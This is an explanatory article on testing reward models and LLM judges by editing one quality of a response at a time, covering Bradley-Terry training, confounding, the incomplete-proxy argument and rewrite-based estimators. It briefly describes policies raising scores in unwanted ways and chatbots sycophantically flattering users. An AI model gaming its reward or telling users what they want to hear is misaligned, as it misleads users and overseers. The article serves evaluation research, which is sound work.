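# Testing reward models by changing one quality of a response at a time

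## What a reward model is, and why it may ignore a quality nobody mentioned

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that rates how good the response is. Developers use reward models in place of human opinion when they train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model writes far more responses during training than people could read, but a reward model can score them all. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some developers instead get the score from a general-purpose language model, which is then called a judge. The word "scorer" covers both reward models and judges.

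People care about more in a response than they ask for. Someone who asks a chatbot for help getting back in touch with an old classmate will not add that the answer should be true, or that it should leave out the classmate's home address. A reward model's score may or may not depend on unstated qualities like these. A direct way to find out is to add one defect to a good response, change nothing else, and see whether the score falls.

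### Learning a score from pairs

A reward model is trained on comparisons between responses. For each prompt, a language model writes two or more responses, and a human annotator picks the better one. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, established this method with about 33,000 prompts. Its annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual next step, in which the developer attaches a small layer to an existing language model. This layer turns the model's internal representation of the text into a single number, and the developer adjusts the weights until the numbers fit the annotators' choices.

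A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the numbers to the choices. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 0.5 gives 1/(1 + 0.607), or about 62%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Only the difference counts. Add 10 to every score and no probability changes, so a score of 3.1 means nothing until there is another score for the same prompt to set beside it.

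For each pair, training computes the penalty $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The penalty is 0.47 when the annotator's choice scores 0.5 higher than the other response, and 0.97 when it scores 0.5 lower. The formula has no term for truth, courtesy or privacy, so the model can learn about them from the comparisons only through which response the annotator picked.

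The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and only the top-scoring one is kept. Rejection sampling chooses examples for further training in the same way. In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained (the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drift from the starting model, because a policy can raise its score in ways nobody wanted.

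A developer can use a judge without training it on its own set of comparisons. The developer writes instructions, adds the prompt and one or two responses, and asks for a score or a verdict. The textbook reprints the instructions from MT-Bench, an early benchmark for chatbots, which list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider. The judge is also told not to let the order of the responses, their length or the assistants' names affect the result. The instructions don't mention privacy or harm to anyone outside the conversation. The six factors are given as examples, so a judge could still take privacy into account, but it isn't asked to.

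Judges now do much of the ranking of language models. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) points out that judges' scores influence leaderboards and development decisions. Many developers also use judges instead of annotators to label comparisons, and a reward model trained on those labels can miss the same qualities the judge missed.

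### The incomplete-proxy argument

Maximising a score can change a quality that the score leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows why with a small mathematical model. In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each. A machine maximises a proxy, a stand-in objective that counts only J of them, where J is less than L. The attributes draw on the same limited resources, so once those are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another.

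If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits must be at its minimum. Otherwise, the machine could raise the proxy by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase one the proxy includes, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 of each and a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, a system that maximises only revenue and engagement ends up with about 7.1 of each and nothing of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. They also prove that optimising the proxy eventually brings total value below any given level if pushing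 the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute has enough room to fall.

All of this depends on competition for resources, and some qualities of a chatbot's response compete more than others. A fuller answer about the old classmate directly reduces the classmate's privacy. Giving a false date doesn't obviously save any resources, although a confident guess can look more complete than admitting ignorance.

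### What human comparisons carry

Unlike the machine in this argument, a reward model has no written list of attributes. Annotators read whole responses, and their choices can reflect anything they noticed, including things they could not have named. Some evidence suggests that ratings reflect more than the qualities people list. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen and Zheng, 2026) compared what 1,396 people said mattered to them with their ratings of 29,347 responses. People who said an attribute was important to them gave higher ratings to models that other people saw as having it. They did not give higher ratings to responses in which text measures found more of it. The text measures may be crude, but the stated priorities alone would have given a designer a poor guide to the concrete features that people rated highly.

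Some concern for other people does enter the training data through annotators' choices. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) searched seven sets of comparisons for features that distinguished the two responses, then checked which features predicted the annotators' choice. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, responses that went along with a violent or illegal request had a win rate 14 percentage points lower, after adjusting for length.

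Other annotators have the opposite preference. On LMArena, a site where members of the public vote on responses, Movva and colleagues found that refusals were associated with a win rate 31 points lower, and that votes against refusals often favoured toxic content. Annotators can also miss a defect, since someone who does not know the correct date will not mark down a response that gets it wrong.

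A less visible failure comes from pairs that are alike. Imagine a reward model so simple that its score is a weighted sum of attributes. One weight, $w$, belongs to the attribute of exposing somebody's address, and $f$ is 1 for a response that does so and 0 for a response that does not. A training pair then moves $w$ in proportion to

$$(1 - p)\,(f_{\text{chosen}} - f_{\text{rejected}})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the reward model already gives to the annotator's choice. If neither response exposes an address, or both do, the second bracket is zero and the pair leaves $w$ where it was. A real reward model is a large network that starts from an existing language model, so it may well mark down a leaked address anyway, but these comparisons do not settle whether it will. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability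 in Reward Learning*, treat the general problem: often several reward functions fit the same data equally well, and even unlimited data does not separate them.

Existing datasets do contain pairs of responses that are alike on qualities that matter. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) examined two of the main ways values differ around the world. The responses varied too little in these two ways for standard training methods to learn which values people preferred, even when several language models had written the responses.

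The way a developer samples responses affects how they differ. Movva and colleagues compared two datasets whose annotators had the same instructions. PRISM's responses were sampled independently from 21 language models, and the pairs differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, one language model was asked to write four responses at a time that reflected diverse values, and these differed more in content.

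Counting values in the text gives weaker evidence. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) labelled 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF by the value each expressed. Information seeking accounted for 37%, and justice together with human and animal rights for 3%. These counts suggest that concern for others is scarce, but they describe single texts, and a rare value can still decide the few pairs in which it appears.

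### Three senses of "unstated"

A quality can be unstated in the sense that the prompt does not mention it. Almost every quality is unstated in this way, because users rarely ask for things like accurate dates.

A quality can also be missing from the scoring instructions. The MT-Bench instructions list accuracy but not privacy, so a judge using them has a stated criterion for penalizing a false date but not a leaked address. An ordinary reward model receives no instructions when it scores a response. The closest equivalent is the guidance given to its annotators.

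Finally, the compared responses in the training data may not differ in this quality, so no annotator could have chosen between them based on it.

Formatting shows how much these senses can differ. Few users ask for bullet points, and the MT-Bench instructions do not list them, yet the responses in training pairs often differ in layout. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a collection that underlies many of the top open reward models. Where only one of the two responses had a list-like structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. A reward model can therefore learn to add points for lists although nobody asked for them. By contrast, neither the user nor the judge's instructions mention leaked addresses, and the responses in training pairs may hardly ever differ in whether they contain one, unless somebody built the dataset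 with leaks in mind.

### Changing one thing

Suppose a user asks when the Berlin Wall fell, and a language model writes a correct paragraph with the date 9 November 1989. We then make a copy that differs only in the year, which we change to 1979. The copy has the same length, tone and layout, but it is false. If a reward model gives 3.1 to the original and 2.6 to the copy, the false date lowered the score by 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap corresponds to a predicted probability of about 62% that an annotator would pick the true version. If both versions get 3.1, the error has no effect on the score. The effect of an attribute is the average change in score, over many responses, when only that attribute is altered. Doddapaneni and colleagues test judges with edits of this kind, such as changing 1987 to 1887, and add paraphrases that should not change the score.

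*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted such tests from software engineering for programs that process language. Its CheckList method makes small edits to the input. Some, such as changing the city in a message to an airline, should leave the output unchanged, while others, such as adding an insult at the end, should shift it in a known direction. The method revealed severe faults in commercial products that had appeared as accurate as people on conventional benchmarks, and Doddapaneni and colleagues cite it as a precedent for their own checklist.

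Developers more often report accuracy on ordinary pairs, the share of pairs on which a reward model picks the response that the benchmark marks as better. But two responses that a language model wrote separately differ in many ways, and Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *RIGHTDIFF* that a reward model can pick the right one because of its length or formatting. In their results, the reward model SteerLM-RM-70B gets 88.8% on RewardBench, a standard set of pairs. It gets only 52.5% on RM-Bench, which penalises reward models that style can sway, and guessing would get 50%. The two benchmarks contain different questions, so style may not account for the whole gap.

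Sorting ordinary responses by an attribute and comparing their average scores does not show whether the reward model responds to that attribute. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which very negative responses also have more typos and sloppier formatting. A reward model that penalizes those flaws will give the negative responses lower scores on average even if it is insensitive to sentiment.

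Testing reward models on edited pairs of responses can reveal faults that benchmark accuracy doesn't show. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models and three judges on pairs that differed mainly in one feature, such as padding, jargon or vagueness. The models and judges disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of cases.

An older experiment with simulated robots shows that a reward model can be highly accurate and still have a serious fault. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a reward learned from about 52,000 comparisons for a robot that feeds a person with a spoon. The learned reward classified 97.6% of unseen pairs correctly, but a robot trained on it succeeded only 60% of the time, against 99% for a robot trained on the true reward. In nearly all the recorded attempts, the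 spoon approached from in front of the face. The learned reward used the signed distance to the mouth instead of the absolute distance, so a spoon behind the head earned more than a spoon at the lips. The unseen pairs came from the same source and had the same gap, so they could not reveal the error, but comparing a spoon in front of the mouth with one the same distance behind it would have revealed it.

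## What it means to change one quality and hold the rest fixed

With the feeding robot, a tester could move the spoon behind the head while keeping it the same distance from the mouth. With text, it is harder to say what should stay the same. Adding a sentence that gives away a classmate's address also makes the response longer and more informative. A tester has to decide whether the extra length and information count as part of the leak before measuring its effect.

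### The effect and its three averages

A response either has or lacks an attribute such as exposing somebody's address. The variable $W$ is 1 if the response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. For a prompt $X$, $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are hypothetical versions of one response, identical except that $Y(1)$ has the attribute and $Y(0)$ lacks it. If $R$ is the score, the attribute's effect on this response is $R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0))$, which is negative when the attribute lowers the score. Reber and colleagues take this definition from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect, and distinguish three averages of this effect.

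The average effect covers all responses:

$$E[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0))]$$

The effect on responses that have the attribute covers only those:

$$E[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0)) \mid W = 1]$$

The effect on responses that lack it covers the others:

$$E[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0)) \mid W = 0]$$

A reward model can score a response both with and without a given quality, whereas researchers in a medical trial cannot observe the same patient both with and without a drug. The difficulty is therefore in writing the second version of the response.

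A test that inserts a defect estimates the defect's effect on responses that originally lacked it. To estimate the effect on responses that already have the defect, a tester would collect such responses and remove it.

Removing a quality from responses that have it can change the score by a very different amount than adding it to responses that don't. Suppose one response in ten leaks an address, and the leaks mostly occur in hostile responses that the reward model already scores near its minimum. Removing the leak from these responses raises the score by only 0.1, but adding one to an ordinary response lowers it by 0.5. The effect of leaking is therefore −0.1 on responses that leak and −0.5 on those that don't, and the average effect is 0.1 × (−0.1) + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.46. An insertion test would give −0.5, which is a poor guide to how strongly the reward model would discourage a policy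 that had already started to leak in hostile responses.

A reward model scores each text separately and has no record of which version came first. If the two versions differ in only one attribute, the direction of the edit makes no difference, and such a gap comes entirely from the kind of response the tester started with. Reber and colleagues' analogy to the way people weigh gains and losses differently is therefore loose.

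Some judges choose between two responses instead of scoring them. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a corresponding measure, the probability that a person prefers a response with the attribute to one without it when all other features are equal. A result of 50% means the attribute makes no difference. The analyst has to choose which combinations of other features to average over, just as a tester has to choose the starting responses.

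### Why ordinary responses mislead

Suppose a reward model gives 0.01 points per word and subtracts 0.5 for a leak. Among the responses we collected, those with a leak average 300 words and those without average 200. The table shows each group's average score, and what it would be if we changed only whether the responses contain a leak.

| Responses | Average length | Score without a leak | Score with a leak |
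|---|---|---|---|
| Those that leak | 300 words | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Those that do not | 200 words | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Anyone who sorts the collected responses into two piles sees 2.5 for the leaking pile and 2.0 for the other. Leaks appear to raise the score by 0.5. Yet within each row a leak lowers it by 0.5, so all three averages are −0.5. The naive comparison adds the true effect on leaking responses to the difference that would remain if nobody leaked anything:

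$$\underbrace{2.5 - 2.0}_{\text{naive}} = \underbrace{(2.5 - 3.0)}_{\text{effect of the leak}} + \underbrace{(3.0 - 2.0)}_{\text{difference in length}}$$

Collecting more responses does not help, because the leaking ones would still be longer. Statisticians call this confounding.

Reber and colleagues demonstrated the problem using a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, a task in which length should hardly matter. They treated the program's output as a reward and changed the mix of reviews in steps, until every long review was positive and every short one negative. The naive estimate of the effect of length changed with the mix, although the program stayed the same, while an estimate based on rewriting each review twice stayed close to zero. On leading reward models, the naive method also gave much larger effects than the rewrites did for length, complexity and helpfulness.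 Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias of reward models towards long responses may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation.

An analyst who cannot edit the texts can try to adjust for the differences. In the example, this means comparing leaking and non-leaking responses of the same length. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) develops the general method for effects on human readers. In one of its examples, a machine-written text contains both a factual error and inflammatory language, so a simple comparison would mix their effects. The paper defines the isolated effect of an attribute as its average effect when the rest of the text has the same distribution with and without it. Under this definition, the three averages differ only in whether that distribution comes from all responses, those with the attribute, or those without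 it.

Adjustment works only if the analyst has recorded everything else that matters and comparable texts exist both with and without the attribute. Lin and colleagues call the second condition overlap and show that the two conditions conflict. A more detailed description of the rest of the text leaves out less, but it can also make the attribute almost predictable. Few comparable texts then remain, and a handful of them can dominate the estimate. Editing avoids this problem when a tester can write the missing version and score it.

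The naive figure of +0.5 is still the right one for predicting what a reward model will favour in practice. If a developer keeps the highest-scoring of several collected responses, those that leak will tend to be chosen. The developer needs the −0.5 only to find out whether the model penalises leaks. *Text-Transport* (2023) deliberately estimates combined effects like the +0.5, which it calls natural effects. Its example is optimism, which nearly always comes with positive emotion, so the effect of optimism without the emotion may be hard to interpret.

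### Flips, attacks and changed prompts

Researchers also edit responses to explain a reward model's preference in a single comparison. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2025) starts with a pair of responses, one of which the reward model scores higher. GPT-4o writes 15 edited versions of each response, one for each attribute on a list that includes correctness, harmlessness and clarity, making the preferred response worse and the other one better. Edits that reverse the model's preference are called counterfactual explanations, and the rest are called semifactual explanations.

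Their example is a question about how to pass a chemistry exam. The preferred response recommends revising bonding types and practising with a friend, while the other says only that it sounds tricky and suggests a book. Making the preferred response vague lowers its score, but it still scores higher than the other. Changing "practise with a friend" to "copy from a friend" makes it score lower than the other.

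Whether an edit reverses a reward model's preference depends on the other response's score as well as on the edit's effect. An edit that lowers a response's score from 3.1 to 2.6 reverses the preference if the other response scores 2.9 but not if it scores 2.0, although the effect is −0.5 in both cases. Jiang and colleagues also calculate a preference flip rate, the share of comparisons in which editing a given attribute reverses the preference. This rate depends on how close the two responses' scores are in each pair.

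Counting flips can also hide edits that move the score in the wrong direction. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, the preferred response avoids directly answering a request about betting on dog fights. Making it disrespectful to the user, or adding incorrect information, raised its score. It still scored higher than the other response, so these edits would count as semifactual, as would edits that lowered its score slightly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their categories do not separate the two.

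Explaining individual preferences can reveal differences between reward models that the preferences alone do not. Two models with the same architecture but different training data both preferred a response that withheld private information about the owner of a phone number. The older model's preference reversed after edits to five attributes, including assertiveness and relevance. The newer model's preference reversed only after edits to sensitivity and informativeness, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that it has a more trustworthy basis. That is plausible, but the older model's preference also reversed after the sensitivity edit, so the example does not prove that the older model ignores privacy.

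Someone attacking a scorer looks for any text that gets an undeserved score, and may change as much as they like to find it. One success proves that the scorer has a fault but does not show how it treats typical responses. A test that edits one quality at a time measures an average over responses chosen in advance, so it can miss a rare fault that an attacker would find.

Changing the prompt changes what counts as a good response. An address reveals private information in advice about contacting an old classmate, but it is the right answer to a question about where the town library is. Reber and colleagues therefore let an attribute depend on both the prompt and the response, so a recipe can be helpful for a question about cooking but not for one about history. If the prompt changes along with the quality being tested, a change in score may be due to the different question.

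### What "the rest" could mean

Suppose we add a twelve-word sentence with the classmate's home address. This holds the rest fixed if "the rest" means the other sentences, but it also makes the response longer. The imaginary reward model that gives 0.01 per word adds 0.12 for the length and subtracts 0.5 for the leak, so the score changes by −0.38.

If "the rest" includes length, we need to compare against a version of the same length, for example one with a harmless twelve-word sentence in the same place. That version gains 0.12, and the difference between the two is the full −0.5. Testers can use a harmless change like this as a control edit. It doesn't remove every difference, because an address is also specific, usable information. A sentence with the address of the school's public alumni office would be a closer match. We can't match the information completely, because a private detail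 has to convey something to be a leak.

Making a response false can also make it dangerous. Suppose a correct response says to take 500 mg of a medicine, and we change this to 5,000 mg. The edit adds only one digit, but a reader who follows the advice may now be poisoned. We cannot change the dose and keep the reader equally safe, because the danger comes from the dose. We can reasonably count the danger as part of the effect, but then we should not describe the result as the penalty for falsehood in general, since a false date for the medicine's approval would be just as untrue but much less dangerous.

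The text around the dose may need to change too. If the next sentence says that 500 mg is one tablet and that one tablet is enough, leaving it alone creates a contradiction, which may lower the score. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, describe an ideal edit that sets one attribute, lets other features change as a result, and holds constant everything else that produced the response. By that standard, we should also adjust the number of tablets. They add that nobody can generate such texts, so they use a language model to approximate them when they make training data for reward models.

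There is no obvious way to edit a response to change its helpfulness. A response can become less helpful because it omits a step, answers the wrong question or obscures the answer with jargon. Helpfulness also consists partly of accuracy, completeness and clarity, so holding all of these fixed may leave little helpfulness to change.

Epidemiologists have argued over the same difficulty with obesity. Hernán and Taubman observed that losing weight through exercise may affect mortality differently from losing it through liposuction, so "the effect of obesity" is not a single quantity. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that this view would limit epidemiologists to studying interventions and rule out states such as obesity or high blood pressure as causes. A reply, *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, defends the demand for precision. The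 phrase "had there been no obesity" leaves open whether people would have lost weight from the waist or the hips, and the evidence suggests that the consequences would differ.

*Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives breastfeeding as an example of a cause with different versions. It can be short or long, exclusive or supplemented, and so may affect a baby's weight in different ways. But *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* notes that versions of a cause may vary as long as the variation does not meaningfully change the effect.

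Testers could make some responses less helpful by deleting a necessary step and others by adding jargon. If both edits lower the score by about 0.5, testers can reasonably report one effect for both. If deleting the step lowers the score by 0.9 and adding jargon lowers it by 0.1, the average effect depends on how many edits of each type they happened to make.

### Attributes that cannot vary alone

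The definition may seem to fail for some attributes. If no two responses can differ in helpfulness alone, $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ do not exist, so there is nothing to average.

Reber and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is unavoidable and address it in the instruction for the edit. Telling a language model to make a response more helpful by adding relevant information or clarification is more specific than just telling it to make the response "more helpful". The instruction defines the attribute under test, so changing the instruction changes both the edits and the attribute. The result applies only to the attribute as the instruction defines it.

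A precise instruction makes a test's result clear, but it doesn't make the result apply more widely. If a test adds home addresses and the score falls, we know that the reward model penalises added home addresses, but it might not penalise an added medical diagnosis. Supporting a claim about privacy in general requires testing many different edits.

An instruction also has to make sense for the response. When Reber and colleagues asked for changes in sentiment, some responses were neutral questions, such as whether the user wanted to fold clothes to the same size or perfectly square. After two rewrites, the options were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". The question had no clear sentiment to reverse, so the rewriting model added odd wording. Reber and colleagues check for such cases and use only datasets in which the attribute is consistently well defined.

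Some attributes are hard to separate only because they are usually correlated. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of completeness and conciseness, which rarely occur together because complete responses often need elaboration. If two features always occur together in a dataset, no analysis of that dataset can separate their effects, but a careful editor can often write a short, complete response even if the dataset has none. Editing can't separate attributes that are connected by definition, such as leaking something and conveying information.

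Reward models can have trouble telling apart two qualities that usually occur together in their training data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on responses with separate ratings for truthfulness and instruction-following. They set the true reward to one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and varied the correlation between the two ratings in training. At a correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.63 in the full dataset, accuracy was 67.8% on new pairs with the same correlation. It fell to 59.7% on pairs in which the two ratings tended to move in opposite directions. With no correlation in training, the figures were 69.3% and 64.5%. Editing a response to change only one of the two qualities tests whether a reward model can tell them apart.

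### Qualities that no single response shows

Suppose a user shares an essay and says they love it, and a chatbot praises it. The chatbot may be flattering the user, or the essay may be good, and the response reads the same either way. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, make this point about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and about discrimination. A low rating for a female job candidate may reflect her qualifications, so the test for discrimination is whether an otherwise identical man would get the same rating.

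The US Supreme Court described a similar test in *Bostock v. Clayton County*, its 2020 decision on employment discrimination. National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock* quotes the Court's instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Here, the tester changes one thing in the prompt, and the outcome is the new response.

Gaebler and colleagues give their grader a tool that removes the user's opinion or the demographic details from the prompt and gets a new response from the same language model. The grader then compares the two responses to see whether the substance has changed. The researchers originally judged sycophancy by features such as praise, but they replaced that criterion because praise can be deserved. Training against praise could make a chatbot less warm without making its judgement more independent.

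They also measure both behaviours directly. For sycophancy, a language model rates the same piece of writing from one to five, once after the user says they like it and once after the user says they dislike it, and the measure is the average gap between the two ratings. For discrimination, the model recommends one of two jobs to a person, one in an occupation where at least 90% of workers are women and one where at most 10% are. The person's description stays the same, but the name and pronouns change. If the name has no influence, half of the recommendations will match the stereotype.

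These tests examine the language model that writes the responses. We can also ask whether a reward model encourages sycophancy, by scoring the same praise and the same criticism of an essay under both prompts. Since only differences between scores for the same prompt carry meaning, we should compare how far praise leads criticism under each prompt:

$$[R(\text{likes}, \text{praise}) - R(\text{likes}, \text{criticism})] - [R(\text{dislikes}, \text{praise}) - R(\text{dislikes}, \text{criticism})]$$

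If praise leads by 0.8 when the user likes the essay and trails by 0.3 when the user dislikes it, the difference is 1.1. The essay is the same in both cases, so the user's opinion accounts for all of that difference.

To change one quality and hold the rest fixed, someone has to decide what "the rest" includes. A first name can suggest ethnicity as well as gender, so Gaebler and colleagues use several names and check their racial and ethnic associations. A candidate's CV might also mention that she captained a women's football team. If we change only her name and pronouns to a man's, the CV oddly describes a man who captained a women's team. If we change the team as well, we have also altered the candidate's listed experience. Which version is right depends on what we think an employer should be allowed to consider.

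## How the edited responses are made and corrected

After deciding what to hold fixed, a tester has to produce the second version of each response. A program can apply a fixed rule, such as adding 1 to the last number, a language model can follow an instruction to change one thing, or a person can write the edit by hand. Each method can also cause a side change, which is an unintended change to something other than the chosen attribute.

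### Fixed rules

The simplest rules treat a response as a string of characters. *BabelJudge* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, uses five such rules: change numbers by a random amount, delete capitalised words and others that look like names, drop sentences from the end, shuffle the sentences, or pad the response by repeating some of them. Because these rules don't depend on what the text means, the same code works in every language in the test, but it can't select the changes that matter. Turning "about 300 people" into "about 301 people" hardly makes a sentence false, and deleting a name often breaks the grammar, which could lower the score by itself.

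Rules work better when a program can check the result. In October 2026, *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* described an experiment of this kind in which a large language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, reads a response and gives the probability that it wrote the response. The researchers use the logarithm of this probability as the reward for training a much smaller model. DeepSeek's instructions are about authorship, not correctness, so correctness is an unstated quality.

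The researchers took 100 correct responses from the smaller model in each of four domains and used a rule to make each one wrong with as small a change as possible. In multiple-choice questions about common sense, the rule replaced the final answer letter. In school mathematics, it added 1 to the final number. In Python programs, it flipped one element, such as "equal" to "not equal", and in SQL database queries, it made changes such as reversing the sort order. A verifier, which compared the answer with a key or ran the code, had to confirm that each edited response was still well formed but wrong. The researchers also made copies of the right and wrong versions with a harmless label, "Candidate response", at the top.

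The table gives the average drop in the logarithm when the response became wrong and the average shift in either direction when the label was added.

| Domain | Drop from the error | Shift from the label | Right version scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 1.25 | 0.67 | 91.5% |
| Mathematics | 2.51 | 0.78 | 98.0% |
| Python | 2.81 | 0.60 | 95.0% |
| SQL | 4.28 | 0.57 | 100% |

A drop of 1.25 in the logarithm divides the probability by about 3.5, and a drop of 4.28 divides it by about 72. Errors therefore lowered this score greatly, although nobody had asked about errors.

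These edits also had side effects. In the first two domains, only the final answer changed, so the response contradicted its own reasoning. In one example, the working arrives at 796 and the last line gives 797. The researchers acknowledge that the contradiction, rather than the wrong answer, may have lowered the score. For 4 of the 100 programs and 31 of the 100 queries, there were no small edits left to try under the rules, so the researchers made the program crash or, in nearly all the SQL cases, made the query return no rows. A query written to return no rows is strange as well as wrong, which may help explain why SQL had the largest drop.

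### Language models as editors

No simple rule can make an arbitrary response ruder or add a believable private detail to it, so testers usually have a language model make such edits. Some prefer a language model even for formal text. In *FormalRewardBench*, Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to put small errors into proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They chose a language model because it takes some understanding of a proof to find a small change, such as swapping two similar hypotheses, that breaks the argument rather than the syntax. They then used Lean to check that the edited proofs parsed but were invalid.

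Ordinary prose has no such checker, and language models tend to tidy it. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to adjust one attribute and "change *nothing* else", but it still corrected typos. When they asked for a more positive tone, it replaced a question about what the user meant by "task rabbit" with an explanation of the service. When they asked for a more negative tone, it changed the factual claim as well, describing potatoes, okra and other vegetables as unpopular choices where the original had called them popular.

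Making a response longer often adds information. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example of padding, the original sentence says that regular exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version also recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. A reward model that prefers the longer version may do so because of these details rather than its length.

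Language models may also be worse at removing something than at adding it. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of a reward model's preferences by adding a behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. GPT-5-mini rewrote a sample of 50 pairs. Two language models then rated the rewrites from 1 to 10 for making the intended change and leaving the rest alone. With a plain instruction, the two raters' average scores were 9.38 and 9.44 for additions, but only 7.97 and 8.43 for removals. Removal scores rose to 9.32 and 9.19 under a fuller procedure, which discarded unsuitable behaviours and showed the rewriter the passages to change.

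Those ratings may be generous, since one of the raters was GPT-5-mini itself. In one example from He and colleagues, the intended change was to ask the user which type of wave they meant. The rewriter replaced an irrelevant question about water waves on the moon with this one, and the score rose from −4.16 to −1.69. Part of the rise may come from removing the irrelevant question.

Testers can reduce unintended changes with stricter instructions and a second model. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus changes every sign of a person's gender in a text, including first names and names inside email addresses. It must leave everything else unchanged, even awkward phrasing, and may mark an edit as infeasible. Claude Sonnet then judges the rewrite. Letting Opus skip infeasible edits avoids strained rewrites, but the test then covers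 only the responses that were easy to edit.

### People as writers and checkers

People can write edits that no rule could produce, and they can notice when an edit changes something besides the intended quality. Reber and colleagues cite an earlier collection of restaurant reviews that people rewrote to change, for example, the opinion of the ambience. But hiring people is expensive. GPT-4o rewrote about 25,000 film reviews twice for roughly $60, far less than people would charge.

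Many researchers therefore have people check the edits, as Doddapaneni and colleagues did for their tests of judges. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges notice when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. One edit turns a claim that a method may improve performance in one river basin into a claim about all basins. Another keeps the claim to that basin but says that the method "substantially and consistently" improves performance. Human annotators had the narrower task of deciding whether each edit made the claim better or worse supported, and the researchers set a minimum level of agreement in advance.

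Language models from three families wrote the edits, verified them and served as judges. A single model doing all three jobs could have missed the same problem at each stage. Human checks also have limits. Reber and colleagues note that there is no objective standard for a good rewrite of ordinary prose, so someone has to read the results and decide whether they are good.

### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues' method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), accepts that side changes will happen and tries to make them cancel. For a response that lacks the attribute, it works as follows:

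1. A language model rewrites the response to add the attribute.
2. The same language model rewrites the result to remove the attribute again.
3. The reward model scores both rewrites, and the tester subtracts the score without the attribute from the score with it.

The original's score is not used. If the original has the attribute, the language model removes it first and then puts it back.

One example is a hastily typed answer about the history of first-person shooter games, which begins without a capital letter. GPT-4o lengthened it, then shortened the result. The reward model ArmoRM scored the original 0.117, the long rewrite 0.155 and the short rewrite 0.147. The extra length seems to add 0.038 when the long rewrite is compared with the original, but adds only 0.007 when it is compared with the short rewrite. Most of the apparent gain came from changes that remained after GPT-4o shortened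 the answer, such as the more polished wording.

To state the method exactly, let $\mathrm{Re}(y, w)$ be a rewrite of response $y$ that sets the attribute to $w$, where 1 means present and 0 means absent. For a response without the attribute, the estimate is

$$\delta = R(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - R(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0))$$

and for a response with the attribute it is

$$\delta = R(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,0))$$

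Averaging $\delta$ within each group estimates the effect on responses of that kind. Averaging over all responses estimates the average effect.

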